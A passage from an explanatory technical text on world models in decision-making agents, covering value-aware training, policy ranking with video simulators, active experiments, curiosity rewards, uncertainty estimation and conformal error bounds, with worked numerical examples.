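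On the original model, the position score raised success from 14% to 70%, but the learned score reached only 34%. Singh attributes the lower figure to the original model's less accurate predictions, which look unlike the real codes that the network had mostly seen. The more accurate of the two models did better under both scores, so accuracy mattered again once the score was sensible.

*Beyond the Next Step* (2026) instead attributes the same failure to errors that build up over a rollout. It reports 36% for LeWorldModel at 100 steps on TwoRoom and 68% for its own model, which can predict many steps at once, although the second figure uses the best of three planners in each setting. But Singh found that rollouts stayed fairly accurate for 75 steps, three times as far as the planner looks ahead. Those rollouts followed recorded actions, though, so the errors could have been larger on the actions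 the planner preferred. Both explanations may be partly right. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) shows the same problem in another latent model, DINO-WM, which fell from 100% to 32% over the same range.

No single scoring rule suits every task. On Push-T, *Progress-JEPA* (2026) reports 69% success with a score based on time to the goal and 86% with ordinary distance between codes. Once the agent touches the block, success depends on exact positions and angles, which an estimate of the remaining time captures poorly.

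### Training the model on values

One way to reduce the mismatch is to train the model only on errors that affect the agent's choices. Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues proposed value-aware training in 2017, and Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, trace how the idea developed. If V(s′) is the return the agent can expect from state s′, the value-aware error for an action is

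| Σ (P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)) V(s′) |, summed over the possible next states s′

If a model wrongly moves 40% of the probability between two outcomes that are both worth 5, the value-aware error is 0. If it wrongly moves 2% of the probability from an outcome worth −90 to one worth 10, the error is 0.02 × 100 = 2. Ordinary training would normally penalize the first mistake much more.

The agent has to know V, but it usually estimates V partly from the model it is training. If the agent wrongly assigns two outcomes the same value, training does not penalize the model for confusing them, and the error in V then becomes harder to correct.

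In 2020, Christopher Grimm and colleagues defined when two models are interchangeable for a given purpose. Choose a set of policies and a set of value functions. Two models are value-equivalent for those sets if, for every policy π and function V in them, both models give the same answer in every state s for

Σₐ π(a | s) [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

One test of a model is whether it correctly predicts the sum of the next step's expected reward and the discounted value of the state that follows. A model can pass this test and still be wrong about everything that doesn't affect the sum. MuZero follows a similar idea, predicting only rewards, values and good moves.

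A value-equivalent model may fail when the task changes. Suppose pressing a button opens the left door half the time and the right door half the time, and both lead to something worth 10. A model in which the left door always opens is then value-equivalent to the real building. If someone empties the room behind the right door, pressing the button is worth only 5 on average, but the model still predicts 10, so the agent chooses the button over a safe alternative worth 7. As the sets of policies and value functions grow, fewer wrong models remain equivalent to the real environment. If the sets include every policy and every value function, only a model with the correct rewards and transition probabilities qualifies. This is why Yu and colleagues argue that a model's accuracy has a definite meaning only for a stated set of policies, values and outcomes.

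Models that don't predict observations are also harder to check. The agent can compare only their predicted rewards and values with what happens, and in many tasks rewards are rare.

### Predicting the reward alone

In the October 2026 preprint *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues propose dropping the world model for some decisions. They study agents that write machine-learning programs and have to decide which one to run, when a run can take hours. Some agents use a language model to predict how each program would perform. Lee and colleagues instead train a model to pick the better program directly.

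They give a small example in which a world model trained by maximum likelihood always leads to the wrong choice. Running a program produces 11 yes-or-no results. One is the reward, and the other ten are irrelevant, like progress messages in a log.

| | Chance of the reward | Chance of "yes" for each irrelevant result | Single probability that fits all 11 best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | (0.8 + 10 × 0.1)/11 = 0.16 |
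| Program 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | (0.3 + 10 × 0.9)/11 = 0.85 |

The model has to use one probability for all 11 results of a program, so maximum likelihood gives it the averages in the last column. It therefore predicts a reward for program 2 much more often than for program 1. An agent that relies on the model picks program 2 every time and loses 0.5 in expected reward. If the same model were fitted to the reward alone, the agent would pick program 1. One irrelevant result, instead of ten, would be enough to cause the wrong choice, because the averages would then be 0.45 and 0.60.

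The failure depends on the model having only one probability per program. If it had a second probability per program for the irrelevant results, maximum likelihood would fit all four chances correctly and the agent would choose program 1. The case shows what can happen when a limited model can fit some results better only by fitting others worse. Real networks are also limited, but in less obvious ways.

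Lee and colleagues also prove, more generally, that the best possible direct choice of program is at least as good as any choice based on a prediction made only from the task description and the programs. Such a prediction adds no new evidence about which program will win. They note that this result compares ideal decision rules, and that writing out a prediction first may still help a real network reach a better answer.

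Their own model, ForeCritic, learned from 5,000 pairs of programs that had been run. On 12,438 other pairs it picked the better program 79.4% of the time, compared with 53% to 62% for general-purpose language models. When neither program had appeared in training, it was right 71.5% of the time. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of skipping the prediction, because the general-purpose models had no training on these pairs. A fairer comparison would be with a world model trained on the same 5,000 pairs. All 26 tasks in the test also appeared in training, so the result doesn't show how ForeCritic would do on a new task.

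Picking the option more likely to win isn't always the best decision either. In another of their examples, one program always scores 0.60, while a second scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise. The second wins more often, but its expected score is 0.31.

### Ranking policies against real trials

A developer with several versions of a robot's policy may want a world model only for choosing the best one. The direct test is to run each policy in both the model and the real world, then compare the two rankings. The model can misestimate every policy's performance and still rank the policies correctly, as long as the errors affect them all about equally. Methods that certify which of two behaviours is better rely on a similar cancellation of errors.

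*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team used the video model Veo to evaluate robot policies. The team fine-tuned Veo 2 on robot recordings so that it could take a starting image and a planned series of robot poses and generate the resulting video from four camera views. They then tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each generated episode began from the first frame of its real counterpart and lasted 8 seconds, and people judged whether the robot had succeeded. Including later tests with altered scenes, the study used more than 1,600 real trials.

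The team measured disagreement between the rankings with the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, they took the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy that the model ranked in the wrong order relative to it. They averaged these differences over the policies, so a perfect ranking scores 0. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 60% and 50% of the time, and the model predicts 50%, 30% and 35%. The model has swapped the last two, which really differ by 10 points, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3 = 0.07, although the predictions are off by 15 to 30 points.

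Veo ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated with the real ones but were too low overall. The team then altered the scenes by changing the background, adding small or large distracting toys, or asking for an unfamiliar object. For the strongest policy, Veo correctly predicted that distractors would reduce success the least and unfamiliar objects the most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06, though both figures were calculated from only a handful of conditions. Every policy did badly with unfamiliar objects, which made the policies hard to rank.

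These results are good evidence for using Veo to compare similar policies on short tasks, but they are less informative about planning with it. The eight policies were all variants of one design and had learned from real demonstrations, so none had had a chance to exploit Veo's mistakes. In one generated video, for example, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. A policy trained inside Veo might learn to benefit from such mistakes, and the ranking would then need testing again. Even with a correct ranking, a developer would need the absolute success rate to judge whether the best policy is good enough to use.

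### Why broad competence requires an accurate model

The evidence so far suggests that an agent can do well with an inaccurate model if the errors don't affect its task. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that this is not true for agents that can pursue many different goals.

Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
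- The agent sees the full state, and its policy takes a goal as an input.
- Goals can be sequences of up to n steps to achieve in order, or a choice between such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Under these conditions, one can estimate the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. When δ is small and n is large, the error is on the order of δ/√n + 1/n, so it shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals.

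In the proof, the agent receives a series of goals, each of which it can meet in either of two ways. With the door that opens on 70% of attempts, the agent could choose between making it open at most k times in 100 attempts and making it open more than k times, where k varies from goal to goal. A competent agent will pursue "more than k" when k is well below 70 and "at most k" when k is well above it. The value of k at which its choice changes gives an estimate of the probability. Near that value, the two options are almost equally likely to succeed, so even a good agent may pick either one, which makes the estimate slightly imprecise.

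The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information, but not that the agent has a separate component that makes predictions, or that it plans with one. The theorem would also apply to an agent trained only by trial and error. It shows that a competent agent must have an accurate model, but an agent with an accurate model can still choose badly, as Singh's did when its scoring rule was wrong.

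Competence at a single task doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, so the theorem allows for an agent that balances a pole well but knows little about how poles fall. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents concerned only with the immediate result of their next action need no model. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best, and its choice doesn't reveal how likely the action is to work. This fits the result for value-equivalent models, where fewer wrong models remain acceptable as policies and value functions are added.

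Even a broadly competent agent can be badly wrong about rare events, because the bound limits the absolute error in a probability. If an action breaks the robot once in 1,000 attempts, an agent that assigns this a probability of zero has an error of only 0.001. Agents with a nonzero failure rate or a limited goal length don't need to learn such transitions.

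## Choosing actions that test the model

An agent that always follows its best plan sees only what that plan leads to. Once the grid agent finds a way round the barrier through the top row, it has no reason to try the bottom row, so it would never record a second barrier there.

Collecting more data of the same kind may not help. Schwoebel and colleagues had language models write a program to model a small simulated software project, using recorded transitions from random actions and without seeing the rules. On test cases covering every branch of the true rules, a program by a 7-billion-parameter model got 43% right, and one by a 30-billion-parameter model got 33%. Going from 100 to 1,000 transitions added almost no new examples, because random actions kept leading back to the same states. Schwoebel and colleagues conclude that the data limited accuracy. That can't be the whole explanation,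 because even the program that fitted the record best reproduced only about 90% of it, so the record already contained evidence that the program was wrong.

### What ordinary episodes cannot show

After a poor result, a developer wants to know whether to repair the world model or the decision rule that uses it. In their September 2026 preprint, Zhu and colleagues prove that the agent's own episodes may be unable to answer this, however many there are. They split the loss into two parts:

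loss = (best possible return − return with a true model) + (return with a true model − actual return)

The first bracket is what the decision rule would lose even if the agent planned with a perfect model. The second is the effect of the model's errors.

Their proof uses a task with two steps, which works like this. An agent chooses one of three doors, then collects whatever is in the room behind it, either 10 points or nothing. Its planner compares only the left and middle doors and picks the left one if they look equally good. Its world model predicts that all three rooms are empty, so it goes left. The left room really is empty, and the right room always holds 10 points. The loss is therefore 10, but the cause depends on the middle room:

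| Chance of 10 points in the middle room | Return with a true model | Loss due to the model | Loss due to the decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 60% | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In all three cases, the agent goes left and finds nothing, so the three records are identical even after a thousand visits. Every prediction that the agent can check is correct. Even for someone who knows exactly how the planner works and what the model predicts, the best guess is that the planner and the model are each responsible for 5 points, and that guess could be off by 5.

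The model's part of the loss can also be negative, because a wrong prediction sometimes pushes a limited planner towards a better action.

Opening the middle door provides the missing information, though the agent may have to open it many times if the contents vary. Zhu and colleagues tested this on 400 pairs of small simulated worlds. The two worlds in each pair had the same learned model and the same record, and differed only in the effect of one untried action. Using the record alone, they identified the cause of the loss 50.25% of the time, about as often as a coin flip would. With evidence about the untried action, they identified the cause every time. Because they built the pairs so that the record couldn't distinguish the two worlds, the experiment doesn't measure how often real failures are this ambiguous.

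### Finding an action on which the models disagree

An agent rarely has time to try everything. If it keeps several models that fit its record, it can look for an action whose outcome they predict differently:

1. Keep several models that fit the record, including ones that are not the simplest.
2. Have each model predict the outcome of every available action.
3. Choose the action whose predictions divide the models most evenly.
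4. Take the action and discard the models that predicted it wrongly.
5. Repeat until the remaining models agree on everything that matters to the plan.

For example, in a simplified version of the software project, shipping a feature adds 1 to the project's debt (its accumulated shortcuts) and then creates ⌊debt/k⌋ new bugs, where the brackets mean rounding down. Refactoring, or tidying the code, lowers the debt by 2. The agent doesn't know k and has three candidate rules. Debt has never gone above 2 in the agent's record, so all three fit the data.

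| Debt after shipping | New bugs if k = 3 | New bugs if k = 4 | New bugs if k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent starts with no debt and ships repeatedly. On the third shipment, no bug appears, so it discards k = 3. On the fourth, a bug appears, so it discards k = 5 and is left with k = 4. The first two shipments couldn't distinguish the rules, but the agent had to make them to build up enough debt. An agent that looked only one step ahead would have seen no useful experiment at the start. If it had refactored whenever it had any debt, it might never have learned k.

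The surviving rule is only the best of the candidates. The rule "Each shipment creates one bug once debt reaches 4" would also have passed the same tests. If every candidate fails, the agent has to write new ones.

When outcomes are random, one wrong prediction isn't enough to discard a model. The agent can instead give each model a weight and update it after every outcome:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability that the model gave to the outcome

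Suppose two models start with equal weights and give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to a door staying shut. If it stays shut, their weights become 0.64 and 0.36.

Schwoebel and colleagues tested active choice on the software project with 108 candidate rules, which differed in k, in how much debt shipping adds, and in how much fixing bugs and refactoring help. For each of five hidden rules, they compared random actions with a policy that chose the action that best divided the remaining candidates. The active policy needed 11.2 transitions on average to identify the rule, compared with 14.7 for random actions. Random actions also failed to identify two of the five rules within the step limit. Those two rules had a large k, so its effect appeared only at debt levels that random actions rarely reached.

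Schwoebel and colleagues don't say how they counted the two unresolved cases. Unless they ran each rule several times, the random policy's average probably leaves out those two hardest rules, because five whole numbers can't average 14.7 but three can (44/3 is 14.67). The two averages therefore probably cover different sets of rules, so the two failures are better evidence for active choice than the difference of 3.5 transitions.

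The active policy also had some help from its tie-break, which was to ship whenever several actions were equally informative. The researchers chose it because they knew that debt reveals k. A comparison policy that knew the true rule but looked only one step ahead needed slightly more transitions (11.6). The candidates also always included the true rule, which a real agent can't count on. The test is small, and the team that ran it also develops OpenWorld, the software it used.

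### Prediction error as a reward

A neural model has no list of candidate rules, so researchers can instead make an agent explore by adding a curiosity reward to the task reward. One simple curiosity reward is the model's prediction error. The agent then goes where its model predicts badly, the model trains on the data collected there, and the agent moves on once the error has fallen.

An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck when the error can't fall. For example, it can keep watching a television that shows random static, because it can never learn to predict the static. This is called the noisy-television problem. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent change the channel. The agent learned to reach the goal much more slowly than it did without the television.

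Rewarding low error has the opposite fault. The agent can do best by staying in an empty, dark room, where nothing happens and every prediction is right. Critics of the theory that brains act to minimize surprise call this the dark-room problem.

In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the improvement of the model instead. Compare a screen that shows one of two images at random, an empty room, and a new lever that always turns on a lamp. The agent already knows the first two. For the lever, it uses the estimate from the earlier door example, which starts at 0.5 and gives the lamp a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes. The log losses, in nats, are:

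| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random screen | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Empty room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New lever | 0.693 | 0.405 | 0.288 | 0.095 |

An agent that seeks prediction error ends up at the screen, and one that avoids it stays in the room. An agent rewarded for the decline in its error gets no reward in either place. At the lever, its reward is 0.288 on the second attempt, 0.118 on the third and 0.010 on the tenth, so it tries the lever for a while and then leaves.

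This reward is harder to calculate because random outcomes can hide a small decline. For a door that opens 70% of the time, a perfect model's log loss is 0.357 when the door opens and 1.204 when it doesn't. To detect a fall of 0.01 in the average loss at two standard errors, the agent would need about 12,000 attempts before the change and as many after it. The agent can reduce this noise by scoring the old and new versions of the model on the same outcomes, but it then has to store the old version.

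Improvement in prediction can also be a poor guide to what is worth exploring. The agent gets no reward for exploring a phenomenon that its model can't yet begin to learn, even if the model could learn it later. If the model forgets something, the agent can get the same reward again when the model relearns it. The agent might also spend its time learning the flicker pattern of a lamp that has nothing to do with its task.

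Disagreement between several networks can replace prediction error as the reward. If five networks have all learned that the screen's two images are equally likely, their predictions agree, so the agent gets no reward for watching the screen even though the prediction error stays high. But disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the networks share. Five networks fitted to the grid agent's first 30 transitions might all predict that the centre cell is open. Sutton's bonus for actions that the agent hasn't tried for a long time avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on predictions, but the agent has to keep retesting old actions.

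### How language-model agents test their beliefs

A language-model agent can write down several explanations, but it often checks only one. In the January 2026 preprint *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues let nine models that read both text and images consult a world model. In four interactive tasks, including pushing boxes to goal cells, the world model was a copy of the real environment, so its predictions were accurate. Average success still fell for six of the nine models, and none gained more than 2 percentage points.

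In the other tasks, the agents answered questions about images, and the world model was a video generator that drew whatever scene they described. The agents mostly guessed first and then asked the generator to illustrate the guess. This sometimes exposed an implausible guess but could also produce a convincing picture of a wrong answer. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several hypotheses and choosing the one that best matches the observation, though they did not test this.

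The evidence for this habit is narrow. Only three models, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 4, called the generator on more than 2% of the image questions. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the study, never called it. The researchers also used GPT-4o to help label why each simulation had helped or hurt.

EvoBelief, an agent by Wang and colleagues, specifies in advance what would count against a hypothesis. After a surprising result, it can keep several rival explanations. If a compound breaks down during heating, for example, the cause could be the temperature, the heating time or the container. The agent runs an experiment only if the result could change a decision it has to make, no accepted rule already answers the question, and it can carry out the setup. It can also use evidence from ordinary steps that happen to test a hypothesis.

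When the agent succeeds by using an accepted rule, that success doesn't count as new support for the rule. Counterexamples can still narrow the rule or remove it.

On ALFWorld's household tasks, EvoBelief with GPT-5.4 succeeded 76.1% of the time, compared with 44.8% for a version that couldn't use learned rules for predictions or plans. WorldEvolver, an earlier system that also learns from prediction errors, reached 61.9%. When all the agents could also remember past transitions, EvoBelief's lead over WorldEvolver shrank to 4.5 points. Wang and colleagues report a much larger advantage in Reactor Lab, a part of the DiscoveryWorld benchmark where agents must find quantitative laws. EvoBelief completed 83.3% of the normal tasks and 58.3% of the harder ones, while none of the other agents completed any. These comparisons test the whole system, so they don't show how much its deliberate experiments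 add to what it learns from ordinary steps.

An agent can also fail because its categories are too coarse to express the right rule. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, a preprint, describe a measure that looks for this. For each combination of object type, action and context, their agent counts the effects it has seen. If there are m possible effects and n observations, it calculates

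q(e) = (1 + number of times effect e occurred) / (m + n)

η = −Σ q(e) ln q(e) / ln m

The value of η is 1 when all effects are equally likely and falls towards 0 as one effect keeps recurring. If the agent pushes doors ten times, and they open six times and stay shut four times, η is 0.98. In a deterministic game, the same action on the same type of object in the same context should always have the same effect, so the agent must be missing some distinction. If the doors that opened were blue and the others were red, splitting the type by colour lowers η to 0.54 for blue doors and 0.65 for red doors.

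A combination that the agent has tried only once also has a high η, 0.92, because there is little evidence. The system therefore uses n × η to decide which types most need splitting. This product is 9.8 for the ten pushes and 0.9 for the single try. Splitting the doors by colour lowers their total from 9.8 to 5.9. A related score steers the agent towards combinations it has rarely tested or that still give mixed results.

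With Claude Opus 4.8, the system scored 78.4 on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games and completed 20 of them. Without this way of tracking uncertainty, it scored 58.2 and completed 12. In some games, the weaker version kept repeating familiar sequences without testing a necessary interaction. But better exploration may not explain the whole difference, because tracking uncertainty also influences how the agent writes its program. In a separate test on one game, programs written with it predicted unseen transitions more accurately from the same evidence.

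The measure depends on the game being deterministic. In a game with randomness, mixed effects would remain no matter how finely the agent divided its object types. The agent could then keep testing them without learning anything, as with the noisy television.

### What an experiment costs

Courtis and colleagues found that their agent sometimes used actions to resolve uncertainties that were irrelevant to the goal, and that it often couldn't have known this in advance. In ARC-AGI-3, such actions lower the score. Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 actions, and the agent has a 20-action plan that works with probability p. If the plan fails, the agent will finish in 40 actions. The agent could instead start with a five-action experiment that would reveal a 20-action plan certain to work. The experiment guarantees a score of 100 × (20/25)² = 64, while skipping it gives an expected score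 of 100p + 25(1 − p). The experiment therefore raises the expected score only if p is below 0.52.

When an agent tries a plan, it also tests its model. The plan either completes the level or exposes an error in the model that matters to the goal. Courtis and colleagues call this goal-directed falsification. The agent still needs to explore separately, because a plan made with the current model may never use a mechanism that the model lacks.

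Some experiments can't be undone. Qian and colleagues give the example of a trapped agent that must choose between breaking down a metal door and crawling into an air vent. They suggest simulating both options first, which helps if the world model is right about the door and the vent. But if the agent has several models that make different predictions about where the vent leads, more simulation won't show which is right. The agent needs a reversible test for which the models also predict different results, such as shining a light into the vent.

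An agent can limit the danger by choosing only experiments that all its remaining models predict to be safe. This protects it only if at least one of those models predicts the real danger. It can also experiment on a smaller scale, such as heating a sample of the compound instead of the whole batch. If every informative test could cause serious harm, the agent has to leave the question open and choose a plan that doesn't depend on the answer.

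## Estimating the model's error before acting on it

Experiments take time and can do damage, so an agent often has to decide whether to trust a prediction it hasn't tested. To decide, it can estimate how wrong the prediction is likely to be.

### Noise in the world and ignorance in the model

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome is partly random, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty, or because the model was trained on too little data, which they call epistemic uncertainty. More data can reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

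An agent can try to separate the two by training several models on the same record. If model i predicts an outcome with mean mᵢ and variance vᵢ, and the agent gives each model equal weight, then

total variance = average of the vᵢ + variance of the mᵢ

The average of the vᵢ estimates the noise, and the variance of the mᵢ measures how much the models disagree. Suppose five networks predict the chance that a door will open. For a predicted chance p, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p).

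| Door | Five predictions | Average | Noise | Disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried hundreds of times | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Never tried | 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

The agent can plan for a 30% failure rate at the familiar door, but it knows very little about the other door and might do better to test it or take another route. An agent that looked only at the average would treat the two doors alike.

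A single network can also learn to estimate noise. It outputs a variance σ² along with its prediction ŝ, and its log loss for a bell curve is, apart from a constant,

(s − ŝ)²/(2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

The average loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error. *Decoupled Drift-Diffusion World Models for Consistent Future Frame Prediction* (Arapin, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a video model this way to predict both the next frame and a map of where that prediction is uncertain. A second, image-generating model then fills in the uncertain regions, such as a surface that has just come into view. The network learns σ² from its errors on the training data, so σ² won't necessarily be large in situations unlike that data. σ² also doesn't distinguish noise from errors that a better network would avoid.

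An agent that knows how noisy the world is can prepare for bad luck. In the master's thesis *Robust Visuomotor Policy Learning in Uncertain World Models*, Seo (2026) trains robot policies on imagined futures that are difficult but realistic.

Error estimates help an agent only if the model's predicted probabilities are right. In *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) argue that a planner's model must be calibrated, which means that about 70% of the events it gives a probability of 0.7 should happen. They added a calibration step to existing agents. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, their agent needed half as many samples as the leading method of the time. But calibration alone is a weak requirement. If a door opens if and only if a light is green, and the light is green on 70% of attempts, a model that always gives the door a 0.7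 chance of opening is perfectly calibrated, even though it hasn't learned that the door depends on the light.

### Ensembles and pessimism

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same job. The models usually start from different random parameters, and each may train on a different random sample of the record. Plentiful data push the models towards similar predictions, but their predictions can differ where data are sparse.

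In 2018, Kurtland Chua and colleagues introduced PETS, in which a planner runs each action sequence through an ensemble and averages the predicted returns. This stops one overoptimistic network from deciding the plan by itself, but it doesn't penalize disagreement. MOPO, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020 for agents that learn only from existing recordings, subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward:

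penalized reward = r̂ − λu

Here u is an estimate of the model's error for that state and action, and λ controls how cautious the agent is.

In the earlier example, a planner with one familiar plan worth 10 and 99 unfamiliar plans worth 8 picked the familiar one only 10% of the time. Subtracting one standard deviation of the error (1 point) from each unfamiliar plan's estimate raises that to 87%, and subtracting two raises it to 99.7%. But if one of the unfamiliar plans were really worth 12, subtracting two standard deviations would make the planner reject it about half the time.

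Another option is to cut a rollout short when uncertainty gets too high. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) estimates epistemic uncertainty during rollouts to train policies for physical robots from existing data. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) builds on that work by using the estimate while training the world model itself. Each training rollout ends when the estimated uncertainty gets too high, instead of following a fixed schedule of rollout lengths. This saves computation, but it may give the model less training in recovering from its own poor predictions.

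*Intercepting the Future* (2026) samples several futures from one model and stops the rollout when their variance exceeds the 90th percentile of the variances on its training data, or after ten predictions. Rollouts are therefore longer during steady motion than after a collision. Because the samples all come from one model, their spread mainly reflects the noise the model predicts. If the model predicted the wrong outcome with little noise, the samples would still be close to each other and the rollout would continue.

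In *Learning to Be Uncertain*, Wan, Gan and Zhan (2026) train an ensemble on videos without recorded actions, using a loss that encourages the predicted variance to grow with the horizon (how far ahead the model predicts). After further training for control, their model did better than earlier methods on three sets of simulated tasks. Growing variance is a sensible default, especially when the actions are unknown, but errors can also shrink, as they do when a robot vacuum drives into a corner. Variance that grows because of the loss still has to match the real errors at each horizon before a planner can rely on it.

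Some agents use ensemble disagreement for two opposite purposes. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) reward an agent for exploring where its ensemble disagrees, but discard imagined rollouts with high disagreement when training its policy. These uses are compatible because exploration provides real experience that can correct the model, while imagined rollouts only repeat what the model already predicts.

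### When all the models are wrong together

Disagreement between models can't reveal a mistake they all share. For example, the five networks might all predict an open cell at the barrier. Training more models doesn't help. If the error of model i is b + dᵢ, where b is the shared part, adding models makes the average of the dᵢ smaller but leaves b unchanged.

The models in an ensemble are most likely to share an error where they lack data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. The robot finds a shortcut it has rarely visited, and its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never seen the forklifts there. Models trained on the same visits could all make this error. Delgrange proposes a separate verifier that would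 mark such a route as uncertified until the agent has enough evidence about it.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Verifier*, make the same criticism of disagreement and look for a check that doesn't rely only on the world model. They start from Bayes' rule:

P(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s) × P(a | s, s′)

The factor P(s′ | s) measures plausibility, or whether s′ could realistically follow s. A model can learn this from ordinary videos, which are far more common than recordings that include a robot's actions. The factor P(a | s, s′) measures reachability, or whether action a would explain the change from s to s′. For example, a cup rising in a gripper is plausible, but not reachable if the action was to move the arm away from the cup.

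Their system estimates the error as follows:

1. A model trained on videos proposes several plausible future states.
2. An inverse model infers the action that would lead to each one.
3. The world model predicts the result of each inferred action.
4. The distance between that prediction and the proposed state is the estimated error.

The robot then performs the action with the largest estimated error and trains on the result. Inferring an action can be easier than predicting a whole scene because an action usually affects only a few things. In a simple grid world, the world model's accuracy fell quickly when the researchers raised the number of objects from 6 to 14 or made the floor tiles change colour at random, while the inverse model's accuracy hardly changed.

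Across nine simulated tasks, Liu and colleagues report that their method doubled sample efficiency and improved the resulting policies by more than 22%. In the grid world, it did about as well as an ideal method that selected transitions by the world model's true error.

These experiments test the method for choosing training data, not for rejecting plans. Choosing data only requires ranking the errors well, while rejecting a plan requires estimating how large the error is. A large distance can also occur because the video model proposed an impossible state or the inverse model inferred the wrong action. The inverse model learns from the same robot recordings as the world model, so the two can still share some mistakes.

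### A bound from past errors

A disagreement or confidence score doesn't give the size of the error. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent can't use such a score as an error bound without a further argument that connects it to real errors. Split conformal calibration provides one:

1. Train the model on one part of the record.
2. Test it on n other cases, called calibration cases, and measure each error.
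3. Choose an acceptable failure rate α and calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Use the kth smallest error as the bound.

With 99 calibration errors and α = 0.1, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the bound is the 90th smallest error. The next error has at least a 90% chance of being within this bound.

This works if the 99 old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th among the 100 errors. It exceeds the bound only if it ranks 91st or higher, and the chance of that is at most 10 in 100. The argument doesn't require a good model or a particular distribution of errors, though a bad model will get a large bound. It does require enough calibration errors, because with α = 0.1 and fewer than nine of them, k is larger than n and there is no finite bound.

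A single bound is too strict for easy predictions and too loose for hard ones. The agent can adjust it with an estimate u(x) of the error in situation x, such as the disagreement of an ensemble. It calculates the real error minus u(x) for every calibration case, takes the kth smallest difference q, and uses

B(x) = max(0, u(x) + q)

If q is 0.15, a prediction with a disagreement of 0.02 gets a bound of 0.17, and one with a disagreement of 0.40 gets a bound of 0.55. The guarantee holds even if disagreement predicts error poorly, because q then tends to be larger.

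The 90% is an average over all situations, so the bound could hold in every corridor and fail on every staircase if stairs make up no more than 10% of cases.

### How planning breaks the guarantee

Suppose 90 of the 99 calibration errors come from corridors and are below 1 cm, while the other 9 come from stairs and are above 5 cm. The bound, which is the 90th smallest error, is then the largest corridor error. If a planner finds a route with half its steps on stairs, the error will exceed the bound on about half the steps, even though neither the model nor the building has changed.

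Weighted conformal calibration corrects for this by counting each calibration error according to how much more often the new policy meets that situation:

w(s, a) = (new frequency of s / old frequency of s) × (π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s))

In the example, each corridor error now counts as 0.55 of an error and each stair error as 5.5. The bound rises to the second-largest or largest of the nine stair errors.

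In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) tested this on 192 one-step predictions from recordings of a real robot arm. They drew calibration cases mostly from small movements and test cases mostly from large ones, which the model predicted less accurately. A classifier learned the weights by distinguishing old situations from new ones, which required no outcome data. The target coverage was 90%.

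| Change in movements | Coverage, ordinary | Coverage, weighted | Effective number of calibration cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| Small | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| Medium | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| Large | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

The values in the last column fall because a few cases with large weights come to dominate the calculation. Capping each weight at 5 reduces this problem, but it lowered coverage to 83.8% under the largest change.

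The experiment's conditions favoured weighting. Mittal and Gupta changed how often they drew each recorded transition and didn't let a planner choose new actions, so every test situation also appeared in the calibration data. They also knew which feature had changed, and their classifier could represent the correct weights exactly. But the grid agent at the barrier has no recorded calibration error for the centre cell that weighting could increase the influence of.

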